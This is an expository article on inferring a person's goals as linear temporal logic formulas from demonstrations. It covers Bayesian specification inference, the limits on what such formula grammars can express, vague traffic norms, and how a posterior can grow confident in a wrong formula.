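# Goal inference when the true goal lies outside the formula grammar

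## How a goal is inferred as a formula

Goal inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they do or say. In one branch of the field, the machine writes its answer as a formula of logic. For example, a robot watches a person (the principal) set a dinner table several times. It then searches a set of candidate formulas for the one that best explains what it saw, and uses that formula as its description of the task from then on. These formulas are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of moments, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977.

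A formula has practical advantages over plain imitation. Engineers can read it, software can check a new attempt against it, and a planner can search for ways of satisfying it that the principal never showed. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) compares the learner to someone who is picking up a video game from a friend and understands what counts as completing a mission well before being able to play it. However, the formula grammar, the set of rules that determines which formulas the robot can build, also limits which goals it can attribute to the principal, and people have many goals that a given grammar cannot express.

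### Traces and temporal operators

Inference starts from a list of atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts about one moment. A trace records which of these facts are true at each step of an episode. Suppose a robot has two propositions, *g* for "the glasses are on the shelf" and *p* for "the plates are in the cupboard". If the principal puts away the glasses at step 3 and the plates at step 5, then neither proposition is true before step 3, only *g* is true at steps 3 and 4, and both are true from step 5. The trace leaves out everything else about the episode, such as how carefully the principal carried the glasses or who else was in the room.

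LTL combines propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators that refer to other moments. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, give the standard grammar in one line:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

A formula φ is either an atomic proposition *a* or a combination of smaller formulas using "not", "and", "next" (X) or "until" (U). These operators can be applied repeatedly, so there are infinitely many formulas. "Eventually" (F φ) is an abbreviation for "true until φ", and "always" (G φ) is an abbreviation for "not eventually not φ".

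| Operator | True at a given step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X a (next) | *a* holds one step later | At the next step the cupboard door is shut |
| a U b (until) | *b* holds now or later, and *a* holds at every step before that | The plates stay out of the cupboard until the glasses are on the shelf |
| G a (always) | *a* holds now and at every later step | No glass is ever broken |
| F a (eventually) | *a* holds now or at some later step | The glasses reach the shelf at some point |

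The operator "until" (U) requires more than the English word suggests. Under ¬p U g, the plates must stay out of the cupboard until the glasses are on the shelf, and the glasses must get there, so an episode in which nobody puts anything away fails the formula. The formula F g, read as "eventually g", is weaker than the English suggests. It requires only that the glasses be on the shelf at some point, so an episode still satisfies it if someone takes them down again a minute later.

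Pnueli's logic describes infinite sequences, but a demonstration ends, so Roy and Huang use the finite-trace variant, LTLf. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) credits this variant to De Giacomo and Vardi (2013). A finite trace has a last step, where "next" has nothing to refer to. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, distinguishes a strong "next", which is false at that step, from a weak "next", which is true there.

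In either version, a formula divides all possible traces into those that satisfy it and those that do not. It does not measure how close a failing trace came to satisfying it, or rank the traces that do satisfy it.

### The template and its prior

Shah and his co-workers developed the method, Bayesian specification inference, over several papers. The 2018 version learns only from demonstrations that the principal regards as acceptable. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) added demonstrations that someone has marked as unacceptable. The journal version, which has the same title (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023), gives the fullest account.

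No program can weigh infinitely many formulas one by one, so the method searches a small region of LTL. It uses a template, a restricted formula shape with slots to fill, based on patterns that Dwyer and co-workers had identified in 1999. Every candidate has the form

φ = φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order

and the parts work as follows.

- φ_global lists conditions that must hold throughout. For each chosen proposition τ it contains the clause G τ, e.g. "the robot is never in collision".
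- φ_eventual lists subtasks that must get done. For each chosen subtask *w* it contains the clause π_w → F ω_w, where ω_w means "*w* is complete" and π_w means "the situation calls for *w*". A dessert spoon has to reach the table only if the menu includes dessert.
- φ_order lists pairs of subtasks with a required order. For each chosen pair it contains π_w1 → (¬ω_w2 U ω_w1): if the situation calls for *w1*, then *w2* must not be complete until *w1* is.

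The dinner-table task of Shah and colleagues uses all three kinds of clause. A motion-capture system tracks eight pieces of tableware, and the proposition ω for a piece is true when the piece lies within a set tolerance of its proper place. The correct formula requires that the demonstrator's wrists never enter a region around the centrepiece, that every piece the meal calls for reaches its place, and that the large plate goes down before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. The clauses have a fixed form, so inferring the formula means determining which propositions belong in φ_global, which subtasks in φ_eventual and which pairs in φ_order.

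Bayesian inference needs a prior, which is a probability for each candidate before any evidence. Shah and colleagues define theirs through a random procedure for writing formulas. For φ_global and φ_eventual, the procedure includes each possible item with probability 0.8. For φ_order, they offer three versions. The simplest shuffles the subtasks and requires exactly that sequence. The second also shuffles them, but after each subtask it starts a new sequence with probability 0.3, and there is no required order between sequences. The third arranges the subtasks in branching trees, where a subtask must precede everything below it and siblings may come in any order.

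These procedures build in assumptions about what people want. With four subtasks, the version with breaks keeps all four in a single required sequence with probability 0.7³, about 34%, and leaves them entirely unordered with probability 0.3³, under 3%. A robot with this prior therefore favors ordered goals before it has observed any behavior.

The demonstrations D then turn the prior into a posterior, the probabilities of the candidates after the robot has taken the evidence into account. By Bayes' theorem,

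P(φ | D) = P(φ) · P(D | φ) / Σ P(φ′) · P(D | φ′),

where the sum runs over every formula φ′ that the template allows. The factor P(D | φ), the likelihood, is the probability that a principal with goal φ would have produced these demonstrations. Shah and colleagues treat the demonstrations as independent, so the likelihood of the whole set is the product of the likelihoods of the single traces.

Even within the template, the sum covers many formulas. For the dinner table with one centrepiece and eight pieces, the version with breaks allows about 200 million, so the method uses sampling. It starts from one formula, proposes another from the prior, and scores both on prior and likelihood together. If the proposal scores higher, the method moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the proposal's score divided by the current formula's score. The method draws 10,000 samples and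 discards the first 100. The share of the remaining samples that landed on a formula approximates that formula's posterior probability.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the step with two subtasks and two acceptable demonstrations, one in each order. The sampler starts with "do both, in any order" and then tests "do both, *w1* first". It very probably rejects this stricter formula because one demonstration violates it.

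### Two ways to score a demonstration

How strongly the sampler prefers one formula to another depends on the likelihood, and Shah and colleagues propose two. The simpler one only checks whether the trace α satisfies the formula:

P(α | φ) = 1 − ε if α satisfies φ, and ε if it does not.

Here ε is the noise rate, the probability that a person acts against the formula they are assumed to hold. This likelihood does not favor stricter formulas. A trace in which *w1* came first has likelihood 1 − ε under both "do both in any order" and "do both, *w1* first". If every demonstration looks like that, only the prior distinguishes the two formulas.

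The other likelihood follows the size principle, which comes from research on concept learning, in particular Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) explains the principle with an example in which someone picks numbers between 1 and 100 that fit a hidden concept. If the first two are 2 and 8, both "even numbers" and "powers of 2" fit, yet most people would lean towards powers of 2. If the examples are random draws from the concept, each has probability 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of items in the concept; *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) states the likelihood in this form. The range contains 50 even numbers and six powers of 2 from 2 to 64, so two examples favour the smaller concept by (50/6)², or about 69 to 1, before the prior is applied.

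For formulas, the counterpart of a small concept is a strict formula, one that few traces satisfy. Counting those traces exactly would require a model of the environment and of the demonstrator, so Shah and colleagues use the number of clauses as a stand-in. They treat each clause as a coin toss. A formula with N clauses then comes out true in one of 2^N equally likely cases, and when a trace satisfies two formulas with N₁ and N₂ clauses, the likelihood ratio between them is

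P(α | φ₁) / P(α | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂.

Each trace that satisfies both a five-clause formula and a three-clause formula multiplies the odds in favor of the five-clause one by four. After ten such traces, the odds have grown by a factor of about a million. A trace that violates the stricter formula sharply lowers its odds, so that formula gains only as long as the principal keeps complying with it.

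In their experiments, Shah and colleagues give ε as 4 × log(2) × M, where M is the largest number of clauses that the template allows. For the dinner table, M is 37, so ε is above 100 and cannot be a probability. It makes sense as a penalty for a violation, measured on the logarithmic scale. One satisfying trace can add at most log(2) × M to a formula's log-likelihood, and Shah and colleagues say they wanted one violation to cancel four satisfying demonstrations.

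The coin-toss assumption also treats ordering clauses as independent when they are not. If *w1* must precede *w2* and *w2* must precede *w3*, then *w1* must precede *w3*, but the method still lists that pair as a separate clause. A required sequence of four subtasks contains six such pairs, so the method puts the chance of a random ordering matching it at 1 in 64, when the true chance is 1 in 24. Each demonstration that matches a long required sequence therefore counts as stronger evidence for it than it should.

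Shah and colleagues tested both likelihoods in a simulation where an agent visited four waypoints in a fixed order while avoiding threats. With the simple check, the inference favored simple, uninformative formulas that had a high prior and that every demonstration satisfied. With the size principle, the inferred formulas came closer to the complete specification. The number of different formulas left in the posterior also shrank as demonstrations accumulated, but not with the simple check. These results are a good argument for the size principle, though in this test the true formula was strict and the agent followed it.

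The argument also assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the concept. If they reached the learner some other way, the factor 1/|h| no longer has this justification. People seem to be partly sensitive to how examples are sampled. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that they follow the size principle more often when the experimenter makes the sampling explicit, though not consistently. A principal who sets down the fork before the spoon out of habit is not drawing at random from the acceptable ways to lay a table, but the size principle will still treat the habit as evidence for a rule requiring that order.

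For demonstrations marked unacceptable, the simple check swaps its two values. If the trace violates a formula with N clauses, the clause-counting version gives that formula a weight of 2^N / (2^N − 1), which is 2 for one clause and barely above 1 for ten. Stricter formulas gain no advantage here because they are easy to violate by accident.

Maximum-entropy specification inference replaces the clause count with a comparison against chance. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) estimate how often an agent choosing actions at random would satisfy a formula, and compare this with how often the demonstrator satisfied it. The formula's log-score is the number of demonstrations times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two rates, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If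 the demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time and random actions succeed 10% of the time, each demonstration adds about 1.76 to the log-score. If random actions succeed 80% of the time, each adds about 0.04. A formula that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance is ruled out. The method is named after the assumption behind the score, which is that traces follow the maximum-entropy distribution matching the demonstrator's success rate, the one that adds no further assumptions. Shah and colleagues show that their clause count approximates the same quantity when the demonstrator almost always succeeds and each clause is a fair coin toss under random actions. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) extended the approach to environments where the outcome of an action is partly random. Its method can infer "reach a yellow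 tile while avoiding red tiles" from an agent that was blown off course by wind and never completed the task.

### When the true goal is not a candidate

All these methods compare candidate goals with one another. The hypothesis space is the set of candidate goals to which the system gives nonzero probability, and it is misspecified when it does not contain the true goal or the true source of the data. The source of the data matters because the likelihood also includes assumptions about how the principal behaves. The hypothesis space may contain the right formula while the principal departs from it for reasons that a fixed noise rate models incorrectly.

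Bayes' theorem cannot recover a goal that the prior leaves out, since a goal with prior probability zero keeps posterior probability zero whatever the principal does. Shah and colleagues encountered this in a simulated task where the agent had to visit three waypoints in sequence and two others at any time. One of their three priors always requires one complete sequence, so it gives this goal no probability. They could avoid the problem by using only the other two priors because they had written the true formula themselves.

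Methods without priors are also limited to the formulas they search. Roy and Huang keep every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the user's answers, and ask the user about traces on which the remaining formulas disagree. They prove that the learner identifies the target exactly if it compares all the remaining formulas and the target is in the class it searches. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, look for the smallest formula that fits a set of good and bad traces, allowing a limited share of misfits. The allowance is meant for faulty labels and sensors, but it can also cover traces that don't fit because no formula of the permitted size describes the goal.

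A goal can fall outside the template and still be expressible in LTL. Roy and Huang's example is a delivery robot that must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

This is an ordinary LTL formula, but Shah and colleagues' template cannot express it. The template places "always" only in front of single propositions, not in front of a rule that starts again with each pickup. A larger template would solve the problem, but the search would take longer.

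Other goals cannot be expressed in LTL at all, so no LTL template can include them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the example of "run as fast as possible", which yes-or-no specifications cannot encode directly because traces meet it to different degrees. A goal may also be inexpressible because it depends on a proposition that nobody gave the robot. Shah and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that all the required propositions are known in advance.

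### The glasses and the plates

In this example, a robot watches a principal put away clean glasses and plates. Glasses left on the counter may get knocked over, so the principal normally puts them away first. But sometimes another person is waiting for the plates to be out of the way. The principal then puts the plates away first if the principal judges that the delay to that person outweighs the risk of breakage. The glasses go first in 80% of the demonstrations the robot sees.

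The robot has three candidates. With *g* and *p* as before, they are:

- "glasses first": F g ∧ F p ∧ (¬p U g)
- "plates first": F g ∧ F p ∧ (¬g U p)
- "no order required": F g ∧ F p

All three fit the template, and the prior that breaks sequences at random gives each some probability. The principal's actual goal is a soft tradeoff that is not on the list. In this tradeoff, more of one good (a shorter wait) can make up for less of another (safe glasses) at some rate of exchange.

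The demonstrations with the plates first are as deliberate as the rest, but under "glasses first" each of them counts as a lapse at the noise rate ε. Under "plates first", the other 80% count as lapses. Under "no order required", none do, because the order carries no information about the goal.

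## What a formula grammar cannot express

In the kitchen example, the robot's list lacks the principal's goal because no formula about glasses and plates alone can state a tradeoff between delay and breakage. Goals can also be missing for other reasons, and even some exact rules have no LTL formula.

### Exact limits

Suppose the principal wants somebody to answer the door every time the bell rings. With *b* for "the bell rings" and *a* for "somebody answers the door", LTL states this as

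G(b → F a).

Like the delivery robot's rule, this one starts again with each event and lies outside the template of Shah and colleagues, as a comparison of two four-step episodes makes clear:

- bell, answer, bell, answer
- bell, answer, bell, nothing

The first episode meets the goal and the second does not, yet every clause that the template can build from *b* and *a* has the same truth value in both. The "always" clauses fail in both because neither proposition holds throughout. The "eventually" clauses hold in both because the bell rings at least once and somebody answers at least once. The ordering clauses depend only on which event happens first, and the first ring comes before the first answer in both. The conditions that switch a clause on refer only to the first step, which is the same in both. A robot with this template therefore has no candidate goal that requires an answer to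 the second ring, however many times it watches the principal answer the door.

Full LTL has limits of its own. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that no LTL formula says "*p* holds at every second moment", if *p* may be either true or false at the moments in between. Take a principal who wants a plant watered on days 1, 3, 5 and so on, and does not mind extra water on the other days. Let *w* mean "the plant gets water today", with one step per day. An obvious attempt is

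w ∧ G(w → X ¬w) ∧ G(¬w → X w).

This formula demands strict alternation. It is false if the principal waters the plant every single day, although daily watering meets the goal.

Wolper's proof rules out every other attempt as well. He considers sequences in which *p* is true at every moment except one, which in the plant example are episodes in which the principal skips exactly one day. He shows that a formula with *n* "next" operators has the same truth value on all such episodes with more than *n* watered days before the skipped one. A formula with four "next" operators therefore cannot distinguish skipping day 6, which is harmless, from skipping day 7, which breaks the rule. Formulas with more "next" operators fail in the same way when the skipped day comes later.

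The argument for this claim follows the way formulas are built:

- The proposition *w* by itself is true on the first day of every such episode.
- If two formulas each have a constant truth value across these episodes, so do their combinations with "not", "and" and "or".
- "Next" removes one day from the front of the episode but also uses up one of the *n* operators, so enough watered days remain.
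- "Always" and "until" examine the days one after another. While the skipped day is still far off, their parts have the same value on each day, and an additional watered day at the front changes nothing.

The same proof covers every third day, every fourth day and any longer cycle.

A robot that sees only one week can use the formula w ∧ XX w ∧ XXXX w ∧ XXXXXX w, which covers days 1, 3, 5 and 7. But this formula requires nothing on day 9, and longer episodes need longer formulas. Wolper also points out that the goal is easy to state by other means. A regular expression can repeat the pair "*p*, then anything" forever, or we can add a hidden proposition *q* that alternates strictly between true and false and require *p* whenever *q* holds. A robot that has a calendar and has been given the proposition "today is an odd-numbered day" doesn't have this difficulty.

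Demonstrations are finite, and there is a general test for whether LTL can express a property of finite traces. *On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic* (Cohen, Perrin and Pin, 1993) applies it to regular properties, which are those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading the trace once. Two fragments of a trace are equivalent if replacing one with the other, anywhere in any trace, never changes whether the trace has the property. The classes of equivalent fragments form the property's syntactic semigroup, where multiplication means joining two fragments end to end. LTL can express the property exactly when this semigroup is finite and aperiodic. Aperiodic means that for every fragment *s* there is some number *n* for which *n* repetitions of *s* are equivalent to *n* + 1 repetitions.

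The watering rule fails this test. Let *s* be one watered day, and let a skipped day follow *n* repetitions of *s*. The skipped day is day *n* + 1, so it breaks the rule if *n* + 1 is odd and is allowed if *n* + 1 is even. However large *n* is, one more repetition reverses the verdict. "Water the plant at least three times" passes the test, because after three repetitions of a fragment that includes watering, a fourth does not change the verdict. LTL can count up to a fixed number, but it cannot track whether a count is odd or even.

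Theorems by Kamp, McNaughton and Schützenberger had already established the equivalence behind this test, and Cohen and colleagues gave it a short proof. They also found a stricter condition for the part of LTL without "until". Since a program can compute the syntactic semigroup from the machine that checks the property, a designer can run the test before choosing a grammar. But building that machine requires an exact account of which traces meet the goal, which nobody has for many human intentions.

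### Soft tradeoffs

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an LTL formula as a function that assigns each trajectory either 0 or 1. A trajectory that satisfies "glasses first" therefore gets 1 whether the other person waits two seconds or two minutes for the plates to be out of the way. If outcomes are uncertain, a planner can rank its plans by their probability of satisfying the formula, but the length of the wait still does not affect the ranking.

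Some invented numbers make it possible to see how far a formula can imitate a tradeoff. Suppose the principal accepts one percentage point of breakage risk for every ten seconds of waiting saved. If putting the glasses first would cause a wait of *d* seconds, and leaving them on the counter carries a risk of *r* percent, the plates go first whenever

d > 10r.

Let the wait range from 0 to 60 seconds and the risk from 0 to 6%. On a chart with risk on the horizontal axis and wait on the vertical axis, the boundary between the two decisions is a straight line from the lower left corner to the upper right.

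LTL has no arithmetic, so it cannot compare *d* with 10*r*. An engineer can give the robot threshold propositions instead, such as "the wait would exceed 30 seconds". Each threshold corresponds to a horizontal or vertical line on the chart, and combining thresholds with "and" and "or" yields regions made of boxes. With *d15* and *d45* for waits over 15 and 45 seconds, and *r3* for a risk under 3%, two boxes give the rule

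((d15 ∧ r3) ∨ d45) → (¬g U p),

together with a second clause that puts the glasses first in all other cases. The sloping line has become a staircase with two steps. If all combinations of wait and risk are equally common, this rule picks the wrong order in one case out of eight. More boxes bring the staircase closer to the line. When the thresholds are in the best positions, *N* boxes leave an error of 1/(4*N*):

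| Boxes | Thresholds needed | Situations decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 9 | 5% |
| 25 | 49 | 1% |

The principal's rule contains a single number, the exchange rate of ten seconds per percentage point. If the principal buys more valuable glasses and the rate doubles, only that number changes, but the staircase needs new thresholds nearly everywhere. Adding a third consideration, such as noise that might wake a child, turns the boundary line into a surface, and the number of boxes then grows with the square of the precision. The staircase also reverses decisions at the wrong points. At a risk of 3.1%, the two-box rule reverses its decision between a wait of 44 seconds and one of 46, although the principal's preference changes at 31 seconds.

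LTL can state the rule exactly, in a very short formula, if the robot has the proposition "the delay outweighs the risk". But whoever programs that proposition must already know how much delay outweighs a given risk, which is what the robot was supposed to find out. Logics with graded truth values and rulebooks that rank rules by priority relax the yes-or-no verdict in other ways.

### Vague norms

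A vague norm, such as "keep a reasonable distance", has borderline cases and no exact threshold. Traffic law contains many such norms, and engineers who want to check whether automated cars obey the law have to translate them into formal rules. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) use LTL to do this in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, and they call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined".

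In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) translated rules for German motorways into metric temporal logic, a relative of LTL whose operators can have time limits. They drew on the German road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Before writing each formula, they restated the rule in precise everyday language so that lawyers could check it. Their formula for one rule is "always, no unnecessary braking". The difficulty is in defining unnecessary braking, which depends on whether the car brakes abruptly. Several other rules depend on similar phrases, and the formalization replaces each one with a number.

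| Phrase in the rule | Number in the formalization |
|---|---|
| Braking abruptly | Deceleration of more than 2 m/s² |
| Driving only slightly faster than traffic on the left | Less than 5.55 m/s (20 km/h) faster |
| Impeding the flow of traffic | At least 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the speed the car could drive |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 2.78 m/s (10 km/h) or less |

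Maierhofer and colleagues list these numbers as "user-defined parameters". For the rules themselves they cite statutes and a legal commentary, but they give no separate authority for each number. The final choice of threshold therefore lies with whoever runs the evaluation, and it can matter a great deal. Their safe distance for a car at speed *v* behind another at speed *u* is

v²/(2 · 10) − u²/(2 · 10.5) + 0.3v,

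where 10 and 10.5 m/s² are the assumed maximum decelerations of the two cars and 0.3 seconds is the reaction time of the car behind. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance comes to about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, which is more realistic for a human driver, it would be about 32 metres. The same gap of 20 metres is lawful under one choice and a violation under the other.

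Maierhofer and colleagues then applied the formulas to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% always kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit, and only 37% obeyed every rule in the evaluation. Badly chosen thresholds cannot explain all these violations, because the speed limit on a sign is an exact number and some drivers still exceeded it. For the safe distance, though, it is impossible to tell from the recordings alone whether drivers are breaking the norm or following a different version of it, and a system that infers goals from behavior has the same problem.

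Researchers disagree about whether numbers should replace vague phrases in traffic rules. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that the rules are imprecise because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, and that automated cars, which record everything around them, can do without the imprecision. In a chapter of Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center regard the vagueness as intentional, since it keeps the rules short and leaves room for case-by-case decisions. They call a concept vague if some cases remain undecided "even if all necessary information is perfectly present". Their account fits the examples better, because even a perfect recording showing that one car was 21 km/h faster than another doesn't settle whether that is "slightly"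 faster.

Westhofen and colleagues wrote many rules in two versions, one to detect only clear compliance and the other only clear violations. The German regulation requires drivers, "generally", to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop if it brakes suddenly. The compliance version requires this distance of every vehicle outside a convoy. The violation version applies only to vehicles outside a convoy moving faster than 10 m/s. A car that follows too closely at 8 m/s therefore counts as neither compliant nor in violation, and a person has to judge the case. This keeps some of the regulation's vagueness, but exact numbers still determine which cases are left undecided.

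In goal inference, designers usually set the threshold before learning starts. Suppose a robot must learn how far the principal wants it to stay from guests. An engineer supplies the proposition "the nearest guest is at least one metre away", and inference can only determine whether to put "always" in front of it. The principal may accept 90 centimetres in a narrow hallway but dislike 110 centimetres behind someone's chair, and no single threshold fits both reactions. In the dinner-table task, the experimenters similarly set the tolerance within which a fork counts as being in its place.

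### Context and open texture

The hallway and the chair are examples of context, which can change what the principal wants even where the norm itself is clear. In the kitchen example, the missing context is the person who is waiting. All three of the robot's candidates use only *g* and *p*, so none can mention that person. If the robot had a proposition *h* for "somebody is waiting for the plates", it could consider

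(h → (¬g U p)) ∧ (¬h → (¬p U g)),

i.e. plates first if somebody is waiting and glasses first otherwise. This would already be a better description of the principal's behavior than any of the three candidates. But the person waiting may say that there is no hurry, or the glasses may be plastic, or a child may be about to run past the counter. LTL can accommodate each of these exceptions once somebody has thought of it and supplied a proposition. The trouble is that nobody can write down the complete list in advance.

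In his paper *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the fact that a definition covers the cases its writers foresaw, but new cases can always arise. One of his examples is an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. The ordinary use of "cat" doesn't settle whether it is one. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness because more exact rules can remedy vagueness, but no set of rules anticipates every case.

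H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961), with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart argued that such questions arise because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and because their aim is therefore partly indeterminate. Until somebody brings a toy car to the park, they have not decided whether a quiet park matters more than the children's enjoyment. They then have to choose, and the choice makes their aim more definite.

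Hart's second reason is more troubling for goal inference because the methods described so far assume that the principal has a goal which the right evidence would reveal. If the principal has never considered what to do with the plates when the smoke alarm goes off, there may be no settled preference for the robot to find. A richer grammar would let the robot represent more possible answers, but it would not help if the principal has no preference among them.

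Formalizations of traffic rules leave out a lot of context, some of it deliberately. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extended the earlier work to intersections, again with feedback from lawyers. It states that its rules do not consider signs given by police officers, exclude pedestrians, cyclists, buses and railroad vehicles, and assume an unobstructed view. A driver whom a police officer waves through a red light may therefore act correctly and still violate the formula. Designers can fix such omissions one at a time because they know about them.

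Other gaps are harder to notice. In the motorway rules, any abrupt braking counts as unnecessary unless it falls under one of a few listed cases, and the formal definition of those cases refers only to other vehicles. A driver who brakes hard for a deer on an otherwise empty road therefore counts as braking unnecessarily. Even a single proposition can have this problem. Westhofen and colleagues describe an engineer and a lawyer who agree on the formula but not on what counts as a vehicle. The engineer trains a car's perception system on vehicles with wheels, while the lawyer who explained the rule does not think a vehicle needs wheels.

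One might try to let a single proposition stand for "no exception applies". Westhofen and colleagues did something close to this when they turned the word "generally" into a component of the formula, but they could specify it only in part. They excluded convoys and slow starts after waiting in traffic, but they note that nobody can list all the exceptions. The formula looks complete because it names the exceptions, but it leaves open when they apply.

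### How much the grammars cover

Despite these limits, small grammars cover many of the requirements that people have written in formal languages. The main evidence comes from *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, in which Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) compared 555 specifications with a small catalogue of patterns. The specifications came from at least 35 sources and covered applications from communication protocols to avionics. Of the 555, 511 (92%) matched a pattern. About 80% of the collection fit one of three patterns, which require that something always holds, that something never happens, or that one event always leads to another. *Specifying Temporal Patterns*, a later page in a verification tool's documentation, reports that over 94% of more than 600 specifications matched.

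The matching was fairly generous. Dwyer and colleagues counted 49 specifications as matches only after adding new variants of a pattern to the catalogue. They also found about ten plainly wrong specifications, and counted those as matches if the intended meaning was clear and fitted a pattern. Without these two groups, the share would still be a little over 80%. More than half of the specifications came from the researchers, their students or their collaborators, but this probably did not inflate the result, because that group wrote more of the specifications that fell outside the catalogue.

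How the sample was selected matters more. Dwyer and colleagues gathered requirements from verification papers, from people who build or use verification tools, and from student projects. Most were already written in a formal language. A requirement that someone had tried and failed to formalize, or had never thought of formalizing, was unlikely to be included. The 92% is therefore a share of requirements that people had mostly been able to express already, so it is very little evidence of how many human goals a grammar can express.

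The figure for the whole catalogue also doesn't apply to the template of Shah and colleagues, which is based on these patterns but includes only some of them. The template leaves out "response", the pattern that the doorbell rule follows and the most common one in the survey, with 245 of the 555 specifications (44%). Only 188 specifications (34%) both apply to the entire run of a system and follow one of the four patterns that the template's clauses resemble: always, never, at some point, and one thing before another. The template may do better on kitchen tasks, since setting a table once is simpler than running a communication protocol.

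People can also write the wrong formula for a goal that the grammar can express. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of an elevator that may pass a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. In LTL, this takes six lines of deeply nested operators. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how students and researchers understand LTL and found that translating from English into LTL was the most common source of errors. Such an error can make the reference answer wrong when a person writes down the formula that a robot is later supposed to recover.

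*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) started from ordinary language instead. The study placed online participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, and asked them to invent a one-player game and describe it in their own words. The researchers then translated each game by hand into a small program that takes a record of play and returns a score. Every program specifies how to play and how to score, and it may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. It can use temporal terms such as "once", "then" and "until", much as LTL does. Because the program returns a number, it can also express how much one outcome is worth relative to another, which a formula cannot. For example, a game can give one point for a short throw into the bin and three for a long one.

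Davidson and colleagues encoded 98 of 106 games for their final collection, or about 92%, not counting duplicates and games that broke the instructions. They dropped six games as unclear or under-specified and two as too complex to model. One of the complex games referred directly to the simulation's controls, and the other description contained several games or levels. They also report excluding participants whose games required too much subjectivity or interpretation, but don't say how many. Those games would be the most likely to involve a vague norm or an unstated context.

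Several features of the study made participants' goals easier to express as programs. The instructions required a scoring system and ruled out anything that was not in the room, so participants had to make their goals measurable before anyone translated them. Davidson and colleagues developed the language as they translated, extending it when a game did not fit, which a robot with a fixed grammar cannot do. They still assume that the translation lost something, since a vague description can correspond to several programs.

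In Davidson and colleagues' count of recurring structures, the five most common account for 47.5% of all occurrences, which suggests that a small fixed grammar would cover a good deal. But 63 of the 126 distinct structures occur only once. A grammar built only from the common structures would miss the unusual part of many games, which may be the part that matters most. They also name a goal for which they see no obvious program, "I want to do well in school". It has no agreed score, and what counts as doing well differs from one student to another.

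Westhofen and colleagues provide the best figures here for a body of norms that nobody had preselected as easy to formalize. Working with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company, they identified more than 160 rules in the German regulation as relevant to motorway driving. Of these, 111 called for formulas of their own, and most of the rest only define or explain terms. The team completely formalized 62% of the 111. The others depended on terms that the team could define only in part or not at all, and about half of those terms were vague legal concepts. Legislators had drafted these rules for strangers to apply, and lawyers were on hand to explain them, whereas few household goals have either advantage.

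## Why the posterior becomes confident in a wrong formula

Even when the principal's goal is missing from the list, the robot's posterior usually comes to place nearly all the probability on a single formula as demonstrations accumulate. It would concentrate in much the same way if that formula were correct.

### Comparing wrong candidates

In the kitchen example, only the order of glasses and plates varies between demonstrations, so each candidate amounts to a prediction about that order. With a noise rate ε of 0.1, the probability of glasses before plates is 0.9 under "glasses first", 0.1 under "plates first", and 0.5 under "no order required".

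The value 0.5 differs from the 0.9 that the simple check of Shah and colleagues would give each order under "no order required". Two values of 0.9 add up to 1.8, so they cannot be the probabilities of two alternatives. Dividing the probability evenly between the two orders corrects this. It also lowers the likelihood of each order under the permissive formula, as the size principle does.

Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for the three formulas and watches 20 demonstrations, 16 of them with the glasses first. Each of the 16 multiplies the odds of "glasses first" against "no order required" by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each of the other four multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The result is

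1.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 19 to 1,

which gives "glasses first" a posterior probability of about 0.95. "Plates first" is left with less than one part in a billion. If the robot watches 50 demonstrations and the glasses go first in 40 of them, the odds rise to about 1,660 to 1 and the posterior to 0.9994. Yet the principal does not hold a rule that the glasses go first.

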